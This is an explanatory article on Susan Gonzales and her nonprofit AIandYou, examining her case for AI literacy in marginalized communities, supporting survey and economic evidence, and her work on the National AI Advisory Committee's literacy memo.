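# Susan Gonzales and AIandYou on AI literacy for marginalized communities

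## Susan Gonzales, AIandYou and what AI literacy means

Susan Gonzales is an American technology-policy specialist who founded and runs AIandYou, a nonprofit that teaches the basics of artificial intelligence (AI) to people with little say in how the technology develops. She calls them marginalized communities, meaning women, people of color, disabled people, LGBTQ people and others in a similar position. She wants them to have AI literacy, a basic understanding of AI's benefits, risks and opportunities, and of how it already affects their daily lives. AI literacy doesn't require the ability to build AI. She has also argued for AI literacy in Washington, where she joined a committee advising the White House in 2022. Some sources spell her name "Gonzalez".

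Gonzales came to AI literacy from policy and community relations. In Latina to Latina's *Why Susan Gonzales Wants You to Understand Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2023 podcast interview, she recalls that another Latina offered her a first job in Washington as she was finishing business school in San Diego. She stayed for almost ten years. Brookings' biography, *Susan Gonzales*, credits her with more than 20 years in technology and policy, including jobs leading community engagement for policy at the cable company Comcast and at Facebook. This work involves maintaining a company's ties with civic groups and the people they represent. At Comcast, Gonzales gave the podcast's host, Alicia Menendez, an early chance to interview local leaders on camera for a company program.

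Gonzales dates her interest in AI to about 2015, when she was at Facebook. The company's one-person accessibility team was working with AI that let blind people use the site, and she was helping with some policy issues. She reasoned that if the technology could do this for blind users, it might do something comparable for women and people of color. She told a less cheerful part of the story on an April 2023 panel, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023). She had been learning from Facebook's engineers and kept restating what they told her in plainer words. After she left, at a time when companies were pulling back facial recognition, she concluded that the AI world, and Silicon Valley in particular, "was just talking to itself" and had no connection to the communities she cared about. Both accounts are her own recollections from years later, but they explain why her teaching material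 pairs benefits with risks.

### AIandYou

Gonzales left Facebook in 2019 and launched AIandYou the same year, according to PowerToFly's *Susan Gonzales*, an undated speaker biography. The records begin later, in December 2020, when a technology company announced in Plus Three's *Artificial Intelligence, Communities of Color, and You* (2020) that it had recently begun helping her build the organization. According to tax filings republished by the nonprofit data site Intellispect, AIandYou was formed in 2021 and reported only start-up administration and fundraising for that year. A project can easily run for two years before it incorporates, but the 2021 filing does not support the biography's claim that Gonzales trained thousands of people "long before AI was a household term".

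AIandYou's intended audience has widened over time. Plus Three described a dialogue between AI leaders and diverse communities, intended partly to reduce bias. In an early description, preserved in the World Economic Forum's *AI and You*, AIandYou educates "communities of color" and publicizes the work of diverse AI leaders. In the Brookings biography, the audience is marginalized communities in general, and the subjects include cryptocurrency, NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) and the metaverse. By January 2025, the organization was writing about "ordinary people" and no longer mentioned the other technologies.

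AIandYou mainly offers free material on its website, much of it arranged by audience. The library has sections on AI basics, the workforce and small businesses. A 2025 press release, *AI and Seniors simplifies complex AI concepts and explain practical applications*, announced a section for older people, with two explainer videos, a glossary, answers to common questions and a list of further resources. It covers scams that use AI, job searches, health monitoring and keeping in touch with family. AIandYou has also produced bilingual resources for teachers and students on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, according to a release reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Breaking Barriers*. The PowerToFly biography also lists a bilingual learning platform and introductory "AI-101" training. The organization hosts community events, and on the AIandYou podcast, which has run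 to at least 13 episodes, Gonzales interviews people who work in AI and technology policy. In 2024, AIandYou also ran campaigns for voters.

Plus Three calls its work with AIandYou a partnership, but AIandYou also paid it $108,000 in 2024 for consulting and fundraising. *Susan Gonzales*, a 2024 biography from the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), lists her on the boards of the Eva Longoria Foundation, the Sandberg Family Foundation, LeanIn.org and EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI. In April 2025 she was a guest on EqualAI's podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, for an episode of its series on AI literacy.

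On January 30, 2025, AIandYou (2025) announced two new directors, Katherine Heller and Brandeis Marshall, who had both advised it from the start. Heller is a senior staff research scientist at Google Research who works on machine learning and statistical modeling. Marshall, a data scientist and author, founded the DataedX Group and works on fair data practices. Their technical knowledge complements Gonzales's policy experience on the board. The other directors are the actress Eva Longoria; A. Shuanise Washington; and Alicia Aguirre, a professor at Cañada College in California who serves as treasurer and secretary.

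### Size and funding

AIandYou is small, with revenue of $805,543 and expenses of $534,394 in 2024, according to its tax return as republished by Siviq, another site for nonprofit tax data. It had four volunteers and one employee, who must be Gonzales, since she is the only person the return lists as working full time. The outside directors each worked about six minutes a week. About 70 percent of spending went to programs, including $116,883 for content creation, $87,231 for consultants and contractors and $65,127 for advertising. Gonzales therefore hires outside help for most of the work, and AIandYou produces mostly media.

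Nearly all of AIandYou's income comes from donations, which totaled $187,069 in 2021, $425,550 in 2022, $330,000 in 2023 and $805,500 in 2024. The 2024 figure is a jump and may not be typical of later years. The public copy of the tax return withholds the donors' names, but its figures allow an estimate of how concentrated the giving is. To test whether a charity has broad support, the tax authority requires it to add up the amount each private donor gave above 2 percent of total support. For AIandYou, that threshold was about $35,000 over the four years, and giving above it came to $1.21 million out of $1.75 million. The remaining $538,000 includes the first $35,000 from each of these large donors, so there can be at most fifteen of them. Intellispect names only one funder, the Global Philanthropy Foundation of Santa Monica, which gave $16,000.

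The only figure for how many people AIandYou has reached is its own. Gonzales's PowerToFly biography gives it as "thousands of individuals across the U.S.", and the notice for a 2025 talk, PowerToFly's *Closing the AI Divide*, gives a similar figure. Neither gives a year or a number of sessions, or reports what participants knew afterwards. It is also unclear whether "thousands" means people who attended a class or people who opened a web page, and those numbers could be very different for an organization that works mainly online.

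These sources also do not show what AIandYou is doing in 2026. The latest activities they record are from 2025: the seniors' series, the new directors, talks and interviews, and Gonzales's award for social impact in North America from the organization Women in AI.

### What counts as AI literacy

The fullest definition of AI literacy with Gonzales's name on it comes from her work on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a body of outside experts that Congress created to advise the US President and the White House on AI. The committee first met in May 2022 and had 26 members in 2023. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

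A group of NAIAC members produced *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* in November 2023. The LULAC biography names Gonzales as a co-author. The literacy memo defines AI literacy as "a basic understanding of the benefits, risks and opportunities of AI" and of how it affects daily life. It ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are not those of the full committee, so NAIAC as a body did not adopt this definition.

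The memo's own definition deliberately sets a low bar. The drafters also list two working definitions, based on a 2020 paper by the researchers Long and Magerko, that describe abilities: evaluating AI critically, using it as a tool, collaborating with it and monitoring its output. Someone could meet the memo's own definition without ever having typed a question into a chatbot. The drafters do add one practical requirement, that a literate person can recognize AI when it is in use. They treat this as a precondition for the rest because people cannot weigh the risks of something they have not noticed. Gonzales made the same point at Brookings, where she said many people believed AI had arrived with ChatGPT when they had been using it for years, every time they picked up a phone.

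Understanding is easier to spread than skill, which suits an organization with one employee and a budget for videos, but it is harder to check. A teacher can watch a student catch an error in a chatbot's answer, but there is no obvious test for "a basic understanding" of opportunities, and the memo doesn't provide one. The drafters want the national campaign they have in mind to go beyond their definition, building baseline awareness first and then specific competencies in working with AI tools.

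Digital literacy differs from AI literacy in that it covers the skills needed to use the internet and common software. According to the memo, existing programs stop at those skills and don't teach the fundamentals of AI or its risks in daily life. At Brookings, Gonzales gave the example of a person who applies for a loan on a phone while an AI tool counts the typing mistakes. People make more mistakes on a phone than on a computer, so the applicant may lose the loan for that reason. She cited no evidence for how often lenders do this, but the example illustrates how someone can have every digital skill the form demands and still not know that software is scoring the typing.

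In practice, Gonzales does not always separate AI literacy from digital literacy. When Menendez asked what Latinas should be learning about AI, she began with online safety and advised them to refuse optional cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. This is standard digital literacy advice, but she tied it to AI by pointing out how much companies can now learn from such data. One version of AIandYou's mission on Siviq also includes creating "digital literacy content". AI literacy can also depend on digital access. According to the memo, about a fifth of American households had no internet access at home, and a free online course does not reach them. The memo therefore calls for offline teaching too.

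Gonzales told the Brookings audience that the aim is "not about getting people to get CS degrees". She described education as a ladder on which money goes to schools in the bottom third and to graduate students pursuing AI doctorates in the top third, while workers in the middle get very little. Her fellow panelist and committee member Reggie Townsend, of the software company SAS, compared the knowledge he had in mind to what everyone knows about electricity. Hardly anyone trains as an electrician, but people know not to put a fork in a socket. The comparison works well for safety but less well for opportunities, since knowing what to avoid doesn't help a shop owner decide which AI tool is worth paying for.

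Skill with a particular company's product is the easiest of these to mistake for AI literacy, because companies often pay for the training. According to the memo, digital literacy programs tend to teach the sponsor's own tools, and it asks industry to fund "non-product specific" programs instead. Gonzales gave the example of a Baltimore teacher, speaking for a teachers' union, who kept hearing from companies that their AI tool would change her life. The teacher replied that she didn't know what AI was, so how could she embrace the tool? Product training would have taught her how to use it, but not whether she should want it. The names of AIandYou's large donors are withheld, so its tax return doesn't show whether they include companies that sell AI. This makes AIandYou's own independence hard to judge from outside.

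### The recipe and the bakery

Gonzales explains how AI works largely through two baking comparisons. At Brookings, she compared an algorithm to a cupcake recipe and said algorithms make both the internet and AI work. On Latina to Latina, she extended the comparison to a bakery, where customers see the finished pastries but not how they were made. Similarly, people online see results but not the algorithms, which she described as instructions telling the computer what to do.

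These images help a listener who thinks of AI as something out of *The Matrix*. A recipe has an author, who could have written it differently, and it can suit some customers and make others ill. A customer who knows there is a kitchen can ask what goes on in it, and Gonzales mainly wants people to be able to ask the same about AI.

They leave out learning. Some software does follow steps that somebody wrote down, like a recipe, but much of today's AI does not. Appalachian State University's *AI Basics* explains for beginners that these systems find patterns in examples and use them to make predictions or generate new content. Programmers write the procedure for learning, and the computer then adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output fits the examples. A closer comparison would be a baker who has no recipe, only thousands of cupcakes with customers' ratings, and who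 experiments until the results score well, arriving at a method that nobody wrote. Gonzales introduced the bakery comparison with face recognition and shopping suggestions, which typically do learn from examples.

The omission matters most when something goes wrong. The bakery analogy implies that the company has a recipe it could show if it chose to. But on the same Brookings panel Swami Sivasubramanian, who ran data and machine learning services at Amazon's cloud division, doubted that even the builders of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could explain why a model gave a particular response. Disclosing the model would not settle the question, because the company would be disclosing billions of numbers. The analogy also misplaces one common source of unfairness. If a lender trains a system on biased past decisions, the system can reproduce the bias without anyone having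 written an unfair instruction, so looking for one would not reveal the bias.

Gonzales's bakery analogy also leaves out that the customers supply some of the flour, since AI systems learn partly from the photographs and posts that people put online. The literacy memo includes knowing this in AI literacy, because people who do not know that their data trains AI cannot decide whether to allow it. Gonzales makes a similar point in her advice about cookies.

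## Why she treats AI literacy as a question of equity

Gonzales argues that not understanding AI does the most harm to people who already have little say in technology. In public remarks since 2023, she has given four premises for this. First, people use AI every day without knowing it, starting from "the minute you picked up your device this morning", as she told the Brookings audience. Second, marginalized communities are furthest from the technology. In a 2024 interview quoted in Her Agenda's *Latinas In Tech Are Powering AI's Future And Demanding Accountability* (2025), she described "a chasm between the AI ecosystem and marginalized communities, pretty much everybody else". Third, people don't adopt tools they don't understand. On Latina to Latina, she imagined someone who runs a small business from a phone and could market it better with a new AI tool, but said her communities would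 not pursue such tools without "a fundamental understanding of what they are". Fourth, people cannot protect themselves from harms they cannot see, such as software that counts typing mistakes on a loan application.

This is an argument about equity because it compares groups. If everyone understood AI equally badly, there would be good reason to teach it, but less reason to start with marginalized communities unless the same ignorance harmed them more. Gonzales's phrase "pretty much everybody else" seems closer to this second argument. It puts nearly the whole public on the same side of the chasm, so the case for starting with marginalized communities would have to rest on the greater harm they face.

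On the Brookings panel and on the podcast, she talks about opportunity and about including voices that such discussions usually leave out. She does not call AI literacy a civil rights issue in either. The notes to a January radio interview, Women@Work's *Susan Gonzales on AI Literacy and Diversity* (2024), use similar language about diverse voices and equitable benefits. At Brookings, Miriam Vogel, the lawyer who runs EqualAI, pointed out that civil rights laws apply when an employer uses AI in hiring. Others use the phrase "civil rights" for AI in general. *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a conversation with the scholar Ruha Benjamin at a Washington meeting on power, protection and civil rights.

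Gonzales's equity argument is that knowledge of AI is unevenly spread and that somebody ought to share it more widely. This leaves open who must do what, and for whom. A civil rights claim, by contrast, usually involves a specific party with a legal duty, such as an employer or a lender, and a remedy if they breach it.

### Who recognizes AI

The best-known evidence for unequal awareness comes from the Pew Research Center. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks published it in February 2023 as *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. Pew had asked about 11,000 American adults in December 2022 to pick out the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as email, online shopping and customer service. Only people who got all six right counted as highly aware, and 30 percent did. The NAIAC literacy memo, which Gonzales co-wrote, cites the results by race:

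| Group | High awareness | Low awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 15% | 47% |
| Hispanic Americans | 23% | 39% |
| White Americans | 34% | 28% |
| Asian Americans | 40% | 21% |

People with a middling awareness of AI make up 38 or 39 percent of every group, so the groups differ almost entirely in how many people have high or low awareness. Black respondents were less than half as likely as White respondents to be highly aware. This large gap supports Gonzales's view that the people she works for often know less about AI. The survey also supports her first premise, since 44 percent of respondents did not think they interacted with AI regularly.

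But the figures fit her argument less closely than the memo suggests. Asian Americans scored highest, although Gonzales counts all people of color among the marginalized. Pew interviewed Asian Americans only in English, which probably raised their score. About two-thirds of White Americans also fell short of high awareness. The memo's figures do not separate race from schooling, income or age, so they cannot show whether a Black graduate and a White graduate would score differently. If the gap mostly reflects differences in schooling, a program for adults who left education early might close more of it than one that selects its audience by race. The memo also gives no comparable breakdown for disabled or LGBTQ people, whom Gonzales also counts as marginalized.

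The drafters conclude from these percentages that Black and Hispanic communities "will become increasingly less able to make informed choices" about AI. A single survey cannot support that forecast, because it measured the gap only once, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The gap could since have widened, narrowed or changed in nature.

Later figures on use suggest that the disparity has changed, at least among young people. In a January 2025 Pew report on American teenagers, Sidoti, Park and Gottfried found that 31 percent of Black teens and 31 percent of Hispanic teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 percent of White teens. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, which measured whether adults noticed AI in things like email filters. Still, the 2023 figures would have suggested a different order.

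Equal or higher use of AI can hide inequality in how people learn to use it. An opinion article in CALÓ News argues that a student at a well-funded school learns to use AI critically, while one at a poorer school may get "canned lessons" and pressure to accept whatever answer the software gives. The article warns of this danger but doesn't measure it. If it is right, the AI divide is less about who uses AI than about who can question its output, and a survey of who has tried a chatbot wouldn't measure this.

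A researcher who studies how people react when robots give them wrong information said on a Brookings podcast (2025) that work on trust in AI has concentrated on the majority population and often left out marginalized communities. As a result, there is less evidence about the groups Gonzales focuses on.

Some of the AI that people fail to notice is harder to detect than the rest. Gonzales's everyday examples are unlocking a phone with one's face and a shopping site's "you might like this", which people can recognize every time once someone has pointed them out. But rental applicants can't see a landlord's screening software at work. The Spokesman-Recorder commentary *AI Is Already Deciding Who Gets a Job* describes a young renter in Minneapolis whose application an automated system filters out in seconds, before any leasing manager has seen it. Through AI literacy, she could learn that such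 systems exist, but she still couldn't tell whether one had turned her down.

### Whether people adopt what they do not understand

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) challenges Gonzales's claim about adoption. In a comparison of countries and six studies of individuals, lower AI literacy typically went with greater receptivity to AI. Countries with lower average AI literacy were more receptive, and American undergraduates who understood less about AI reported using it more for their assignments. Gonzales's claim is intuitive, though, and people in four other surveys also predicted that those who knew more about AI would be keener to use it.

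Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that writes a poem or tells a joke appears to have something only humans have, and the awe this produces makes people want to use it. Someone who knows that the program is matching patterns feels less awe. People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI even though they tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical.

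This last detail helps reconcile the study with the literacy memo, which states that people who understand AI better tend to view it more positively. Both can be true if people who know little about AI distrust it but use it anyway. But Gonzales's premise is about use, and it doesn't hold as a general rule, because people do adopt tools they don't understand. Most of her own examples show this. People can unlock a phone with face recognition, for instance, without knowing what face recognition is.

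A narrower version of the argument holds up better. The link between low AI literacy and receptivity to AI was strongest for tasks that seemed to call for human qualities. It did not appear for plainer work, such as analyzing test results, which inspires little awe. A shop owner who knows little about AI might therefore be drawn to a chatbot that writes her advertisements but pass over a duller tool that predicts which customers are likely to come back. The duller tool may be worth more to her, but she would need some understanding of AI to see why.

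To benefit from AI, a receptive owner still has to choose among products, check what they produce and notice when she is paying for something useless. Practical help may matter more here than an explanation of algorithms. *The Role Technical Assistance Can Play in AI Adoption*, from a San Francisco Fed series on low- and moderate-income communities, likens using AI to driving, where knowing the traffic rules matters more than knowing what happens under the hood. Many of the people the Fed's researchers spoke to were still learning those rules. The article suggests technical assistance for people who could benefit. This is slower and more expensive than a video because somebody has to look at each business.

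Tully and colleagues also took their results to suggest that companies might do well to market AI to people who know less about it, and that explaining the technology could reduce its appeal. This should alarm Gonzales, and it gives her a better argument than the one she makes. If the least informed customers are the easiest to win, they will also be the most exposed to poor products and careless uses of their data. The main reason to teach them is then to protect them. An AIandYou lesson could succeed even if it left some people using AI less.

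### The loan application

Gonzales's most concrete example of a hidden harm is a loan application typed on a phone. She told the Brookings audience that the AI tool "will track how many mistakes you make". For typing on a phone to lose someone the loan this way, it must cause the mistakes, the lender must record them, and they must affect the decision.

Companies that extend credit can use such signals. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020) studied a German online retailer that let customers pay after receiving their goods. The retailer recorded simple traces each customer left on the site, including device type, email provider and whether the customer had mistyped their email address. Customers who mistyped it were much more likely not to pay. Together, these traces predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score.

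Her example is plausible and has some evidence behind it, but Gonzales presented as routine something that a lender could do and that some may be doing. The study covers one German shop and does not establish that American lenders commonly count typing mistakes or reject people over them. Outsiders have trouble finding out because, as Brookings' *Will AI democratize financial services?* points out, consumers have little transparency into how financial firms use AI.

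Even if typing errors do predict default, as the German result suggests, using them can be unfair because the same error can have different causes. Suppose most of a lender's past customers applied on computers, and those with four typing mistakes defaulted more often than those with one. A model trained on these records will give a lower score to anyone with four mistakes, including someone who is just as likely to repay but is typing with a thumb on a small screen. The lender could correct for this by comparing phone applicants only with one another. But once the model has the device as an input, it can also lower scores for phone use, and in the German data customers on phones did default more often than customers on desktop computers. An applicant who owns no computer can therefore be at a disadvantage whether or not the model includes the device.

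Knowing about the risk might help her before she applies. She could check her typing, borrow a computer at a library or go to a branch. These precautions are easy, and Gonzales is right that nobody takes them without having heard of the risk. But they work only on signals the applicant can control, and only while few people take them. If everyone typed carefully, typing mistakes would be of little use to the lender, and it would have reason to look for other signals.

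After a lender rejects an applicant, knowing her legal rights is more useful to her than knowing how AI works. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision if they ask, even if the lender used a complicated model. An applicant who knows this can demand those reasons without understanding algorithms, though knowing that software may have scored her typing could help her doubt a vague answer.

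Applicants can do nothing to prevent many of the harms in lending. The Spokesman-Recorder commentary describes a hypothetical business owner whose lender assesses him with a model built on decades of redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there. Careful typing would not help him. The lender has to fix the problem, or someone else has to test the model and sue the lender.

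The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Let Me In* (2021) advertises an episode of the AIandYou podcast in which Gonzales interviewed Michael Akinwumi, who worked for the alliance on removing bias from the AI used in housing and mortgage lending. The episode came more than a year before her Brookings remarks and deals more directly than they do with where a borrower's problem could be fixed.

### Whose job it is

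The lending cases raise a broader objection, that AI literacy relies on individuals to defend themselves against practices that companies should avoid and the law should forbid. A member of the Brookings audience made nearly the same point, asking the panel whether the provider or the user had to catch disinformation as AI spread to people who would take its output at face value. Reggie Townsend of SAS replied that the committee's draft report did not explicitly settle the matter. He wanted both public education and enforcement, and thought officials should check how existing laws applied before writing new ones. Gonzales did not address the question.

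Several writers who care about AI literacy make the same point. In *danah boyd on Thinking Critically about the Systems That Shape Us*, an interview from the series In AI We Trust?, which later featured Gonzales, the technology researcher danah boyd asks who is designing AI systems and what kind of future they are building. GCDI's *Thoughts on Situating AI Literacy*, from the City University of New York, attributes the unequal spread of benefits and harms partly to companies releasing AI straight to consumers without regulation. Star Tribune's *AI literacy is power*, an opinion article in favor of AI literacy, observes that President Trump may support teaching it in schools but also rescinded Biden-era safety protocols, while companies lobby against legislation. A government or company can evidently support AI literacy easily while opposing every rule that would bind it.

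Teaching AI literacy also raises an equity problem. A ban on scoring typing errors would protect even borrowers who had never heard of AI, while a lesson on the practice protects only those who attend. People with free time, good English and a home internet connection are the easiest to reach, so the lessons could widen the gap they are meant to close unless teachers deliberately reach everyone else.

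Gonzales criticizes companies sharply, which is the best evidence that she doesn't blame the uninformed. When the Brookings moderator asked about trustworthy AI, she said she found it ironic that chief executives were announcing their commitment to it a week after they had "decimated their ethical AI departments". She said one large company's pledge looked as if someone had taken a saltshaker and sprinkled it with "aspire to", "strive to" and "aim to". On what trustworthy AI meant, she said, "TBD, I guess." She named no company, though she agreed that it wasn't Townsend's. The news outlet Platformer had reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off one of its AI ethics teams, but nothing Gonzales said identifies Microsoft as her target.

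Her complaint about sincerity is fair, since a promise to "aim to" do something is nearly impossible to break. But she did not say what should happen to a company that fires its ethics staff, or propose a rule that would make the promise binding.

Her advice to refuse optional cookies has the same limit. She told Latina to Latina's listeners that she does it on every new website, through a "teeny tiny little option", because "I feel it gives me power over what is accessed about me." The advice is sound and requires only time, but it leaves individuals to repeat the same small task on every site because companies chose to make the option tiny. A law requiring optional cookies to be off unless the visitor turns them on would spare everyone that work. Individuals also can't refuse where a company offers no choice. The literacy memo records the complaint, from individuals and journalists, that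 people whose data trained AI had no real alternative to agreeing.

The usual reply is that people have to understand a technology before they can demand rules for it. MacArthur Foundation's *Demystifying AI to Shape Its Future* profiles a similar project, A People's Guide to Tech, whose founder, the artist Mother Cyborg, hopes that advance knowledge of the technology will give people "the agency to shape the future". This is a reasonable account of how literacy could lead to regulation, and it would make the objection an argument for literacy, because informed borrowers could press for the ban that protects uninformed ones. But people would have to move from coping privately with a system to acting with others to change it, and learning to adjust cookie settings or type carefully does not teach them to do that. Literacy teaching would have to include where to complain, whom to join and what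 to ask a legislator for.

### The closing window

By 2025, urgency had become a large part of Gonzales's message. She appeared on *In AI We Trust?* in the episode *Bridging the Gap Between Technology and Communities with Susan Gonzales* (Vogel, 2025), released on April 7. According to the show's summary, she talked about overcoming fear, building basic knowledge and understanding how AI affects jobs and small businesses, so that everyone can benefit before the "window" closes. The notice for her PowerToFly talk that year has a similar warning about a knowledge gap that could widen into "a full-blown digital divide". Both descriptions come from the organizers, who don't specify when the window would close or why.

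One possible mechanism is that early learners gain a lasting advantage. A business that uses AI well this year earns more and can spend more on AI next year, while its competitor falls behind. Another is that companies and governments are deciding now how AI products and rules will be designed, and groups that arrive later will have to live with those decisions. The second mechanism fits Gonzales's wish to bring new voices into the discussion, but addressing it would require teaching people how to take part in decisions, which goes well beyond the basics.

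Events since then fit the idea of a widening gap better than that of a closing window for catching up. Karim (2026), in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, reports from the United Nations that persistent structural barriers still impede fair access to AI and deepen the digital divide. The report covers the whole world, and explaining AI to people is not enough to remove such barriers. It also identifies no point after which catching up becomes impossible. Starting late may even be easier in one respect, because particular tools change so fast that much of what people learned about them in 2023 is already out of date, while learning that software may be judging a loan application takes a few minutes in any year. The stronger reason to hurry is that losses accumulate in the meantime. For example, someone who learns in 2027 why a lender turned her down in 2025 has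 gone two years without the loan.

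## Her work on the National AI Advisory Committee

Gonzales served on NAIAC from April 2022 to April 2025, where she could make her case for AI literacy to the White House. Congress provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill. According to HSToday, the Commerce Department set up the committee in September 2021, with administrative support from its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

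NIST's April 2022 announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, lists the first members. Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and another ran a software trade association. Only one, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, came from organized labor. The committee could advise the President but had no power to make rules or spend money on programs.

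In the committee's first year, Gonzales served on the workforce group, one of five working groups. The committee then reorganized, as NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) explains, and she and Reggie Townsend of SAS became co-chairs of a group on AI education and awareness. The group's other two members were academics. According to her LULAC biography, Gonzales also joined an AI safety consortium run by NIST.

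The minutes reveal little about what she personally contributed. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for February 22 summarize an update from the education group without naming the speaker. The group had recommended a national literacy campaign and planned more specific proposals based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Gonzales attended remotely and voted for three recommendations on police use of AI, which called on federal law enforcement agencies to disclose more of their AI tools and publish policies for the riskiest ones. At Brookings she had criticized companies without proposing a rule, so these votes are useful evidence that she supports some binding requirements, although nobody voted against any of the three and they would bind government agencies, not companies.

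She was also one of six members at a July 10, 2024 session, according to NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024). The session was part of a three-day series in which civil society groups, unions and others briefed the committee.

### Workers in augmented jobs

Gonzales's views on workers are easier to establish because she stated them herself on the April 2023 Brookings panel. She complained that funding doesn't reach the middle levels of education, then asked "Who's the voice of the workers when it comes to AI" and who was teaching them what it is.

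An aide to Representative Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked the panel how to reach people who already have jobs and may never return to college. Gonzales answered with a news story about telecom call centers where software graded every word that customer service staff spoke. The companies' numbers improved, but in some cases the stress made people quit. These were augmented jobs, in which AI takes over or directs some tasks while a person keeps the job. She said nobody seemed to be asking employers what they were doing to "help your workers adapt to augmented jobs", or what happened after the AI vendor trained the staff and left.

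It is a good question, and it puts responsibility on the employer, which her loan example does not. Her explanation for why people were leaving is less convincing. She said they were "not familiar with that type of work", which treats the problem as a lack of training. But a worker can understand how software grades her and still find it unbearable to have every word graded. The employer might help more by grading fewer calls or letting workers challenge their scores.

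The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), found that agents, especially new ones, were less likely to leave when they had an AI assistant. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents who had it resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, by around 30 percent, while the most experienced gained little. Customers also became more polite. The turnover finding is weaker than the productivity finding because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person's departures before and after getting the assistant. If managers gave the assistant first to people they expected to stay, its effect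 on turnover would look larger than it was.

The study is compatible with Gonzales's example because the two tools do different things. An agent could ignore the assistant's suggestions, but staff in her story could not ignore a grade. Gonzales told the panel that when people say AI augments jobs, she asks "so how so?" The answer matters because employers can describe both jobs as augmented. The study also suggests that AI can help the least experienced workers, provided the employer uses it for that purpose.

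But they have to get hired first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Economists still dispute how much of this AI caused. The study mainly compares workers by age, so it provides little evidence about most of the groups Gonzales speaks for.

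The evidence about women is better. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that in rich countries 9.6 percent of women's jobs were in the category most exposed to automation by generative AI, compared with 3.5 percent of men's, largely because women do more clerical work. This supports Gonzales's concern about administrative staff, though exposure measures what AI could do in a job rather than actual job losses.

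NAIAC's literacy memo similarly argues that Black workers face more automation because more of them work in support roles. The memo uses some other job figures carelessly. It says that 80 percent of American workers "will have some tasks affected" by language models, although the underlying research estimated what the models could affect. Its forecast that 30 percent of jobs will be at risk by the mid-2030s dates from 2018, well before ChatGPT.

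The committee's workforce group, which Gonzales had left by 2024, moved away from training as the main remedy. In its plans for that year, NAIAC criticized a "narrow reliance on reskilling" and proposed looking at how workers could get the money and time to prepare for a changing economy. A call-center worker who wants to retrain may need paid time to do it more than an explanation of AI. Teaching her the basics is still worthwhile, but it meets only a small part of her needs.

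### The literacy memo

The memo grew partly out of briefings the committee held on June 20, 22 and 27, 2023. The year-two report lists 27 speakers, from groups such as the NAACP, the American Association of People with Disabilities, Queer in AI and Indigenous in AI. Several wanted material in multiple languages, taught in person by local groups that people already trust. Representatives of disabled and LGBTQ people asked for guidance on how to tell whether an AI system had made a decision about someone, particularly a discriminatory one.

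Seven speakers came from unions, among them Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-center staff, and Rob Weil of the American Federation of Teachers. The memo's appendix summarizes the feedback by group but has no entry for unions, and the memo quotes no union speakers. The omission is strange because one of the memo's co-authors had asked, two months before the briefings, who spoke for workers.

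It is uncertain how much of the memo Gonzales wrote. The LULAC biography calls her a co-author, but the memo credits no member. It thanks Sterlina Smith and Kristi Boyd for research and support. Several of its web links contain Smith's SAS email address, so SAS, Townsend's company, evidently contributed some of the work.

The drafters make four recommendations:

1. The government should create a national AI literacy campaign. It should give priority to students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI is most likely to displace.
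2. The campaign should follow the model of the Biden administration's digital equity program, which paid for internet skills and access.
3. Schools, colleges and professional bodies should teach AI literacy. Doctors, social workers and lawyers could meet it in their licensing or continuing education, and unions could demand training in contract negotiations.
4. The government should support informal teaching through libraries, museums, broadcasters, social media and community organizations.

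The second recommendation contains most of the details of how the campaign would work. Companies, federal agencies and nonprofits would run it together, with a website and an app listing existing courses. Companies would voluntarily fund teaching that did not promote their own products. Agencies such as the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs would volunteer to reclassify some existing grants so that nonprofits could spend them on AI literacy. Reclassifying grants is quicker than persuading Congress to provide new money, but it would leave less money for the grants' other uses.

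The memo also proposes an AI Literacy Fund, modeled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Universal Service Fund has a dependable income because telecom companies have to pay into it. Companies that develop or use AI "could" pay into the AI Literacy Fund voluntarily, so they could also stop in a bad year or attach conditions that suited them. As an alternative, the memo suggests asking Congress to consider raising revenue, which would be closer to how the Universal Service Fund works, but it does not say from whom or how much. The memo contains no budget or timetable for the campaign and names no agency to lead it.

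AIandYou is the kind of nonprofit that would qualify for this money. That doesn't make the proposal self-serving, since it would also help thousands of other organizations, many of them much larger. But the memo should have included a statement about members whose own organizations might apply.

The recommendations also do little about the request for ways to detect AI decisions. As with the Minneapolis renter, only the company using the software, or its vendor, can tell an applicant whether the software screened her. The drafters repeat the request among their key takeaways but do not recommend that anyone disclose anything.

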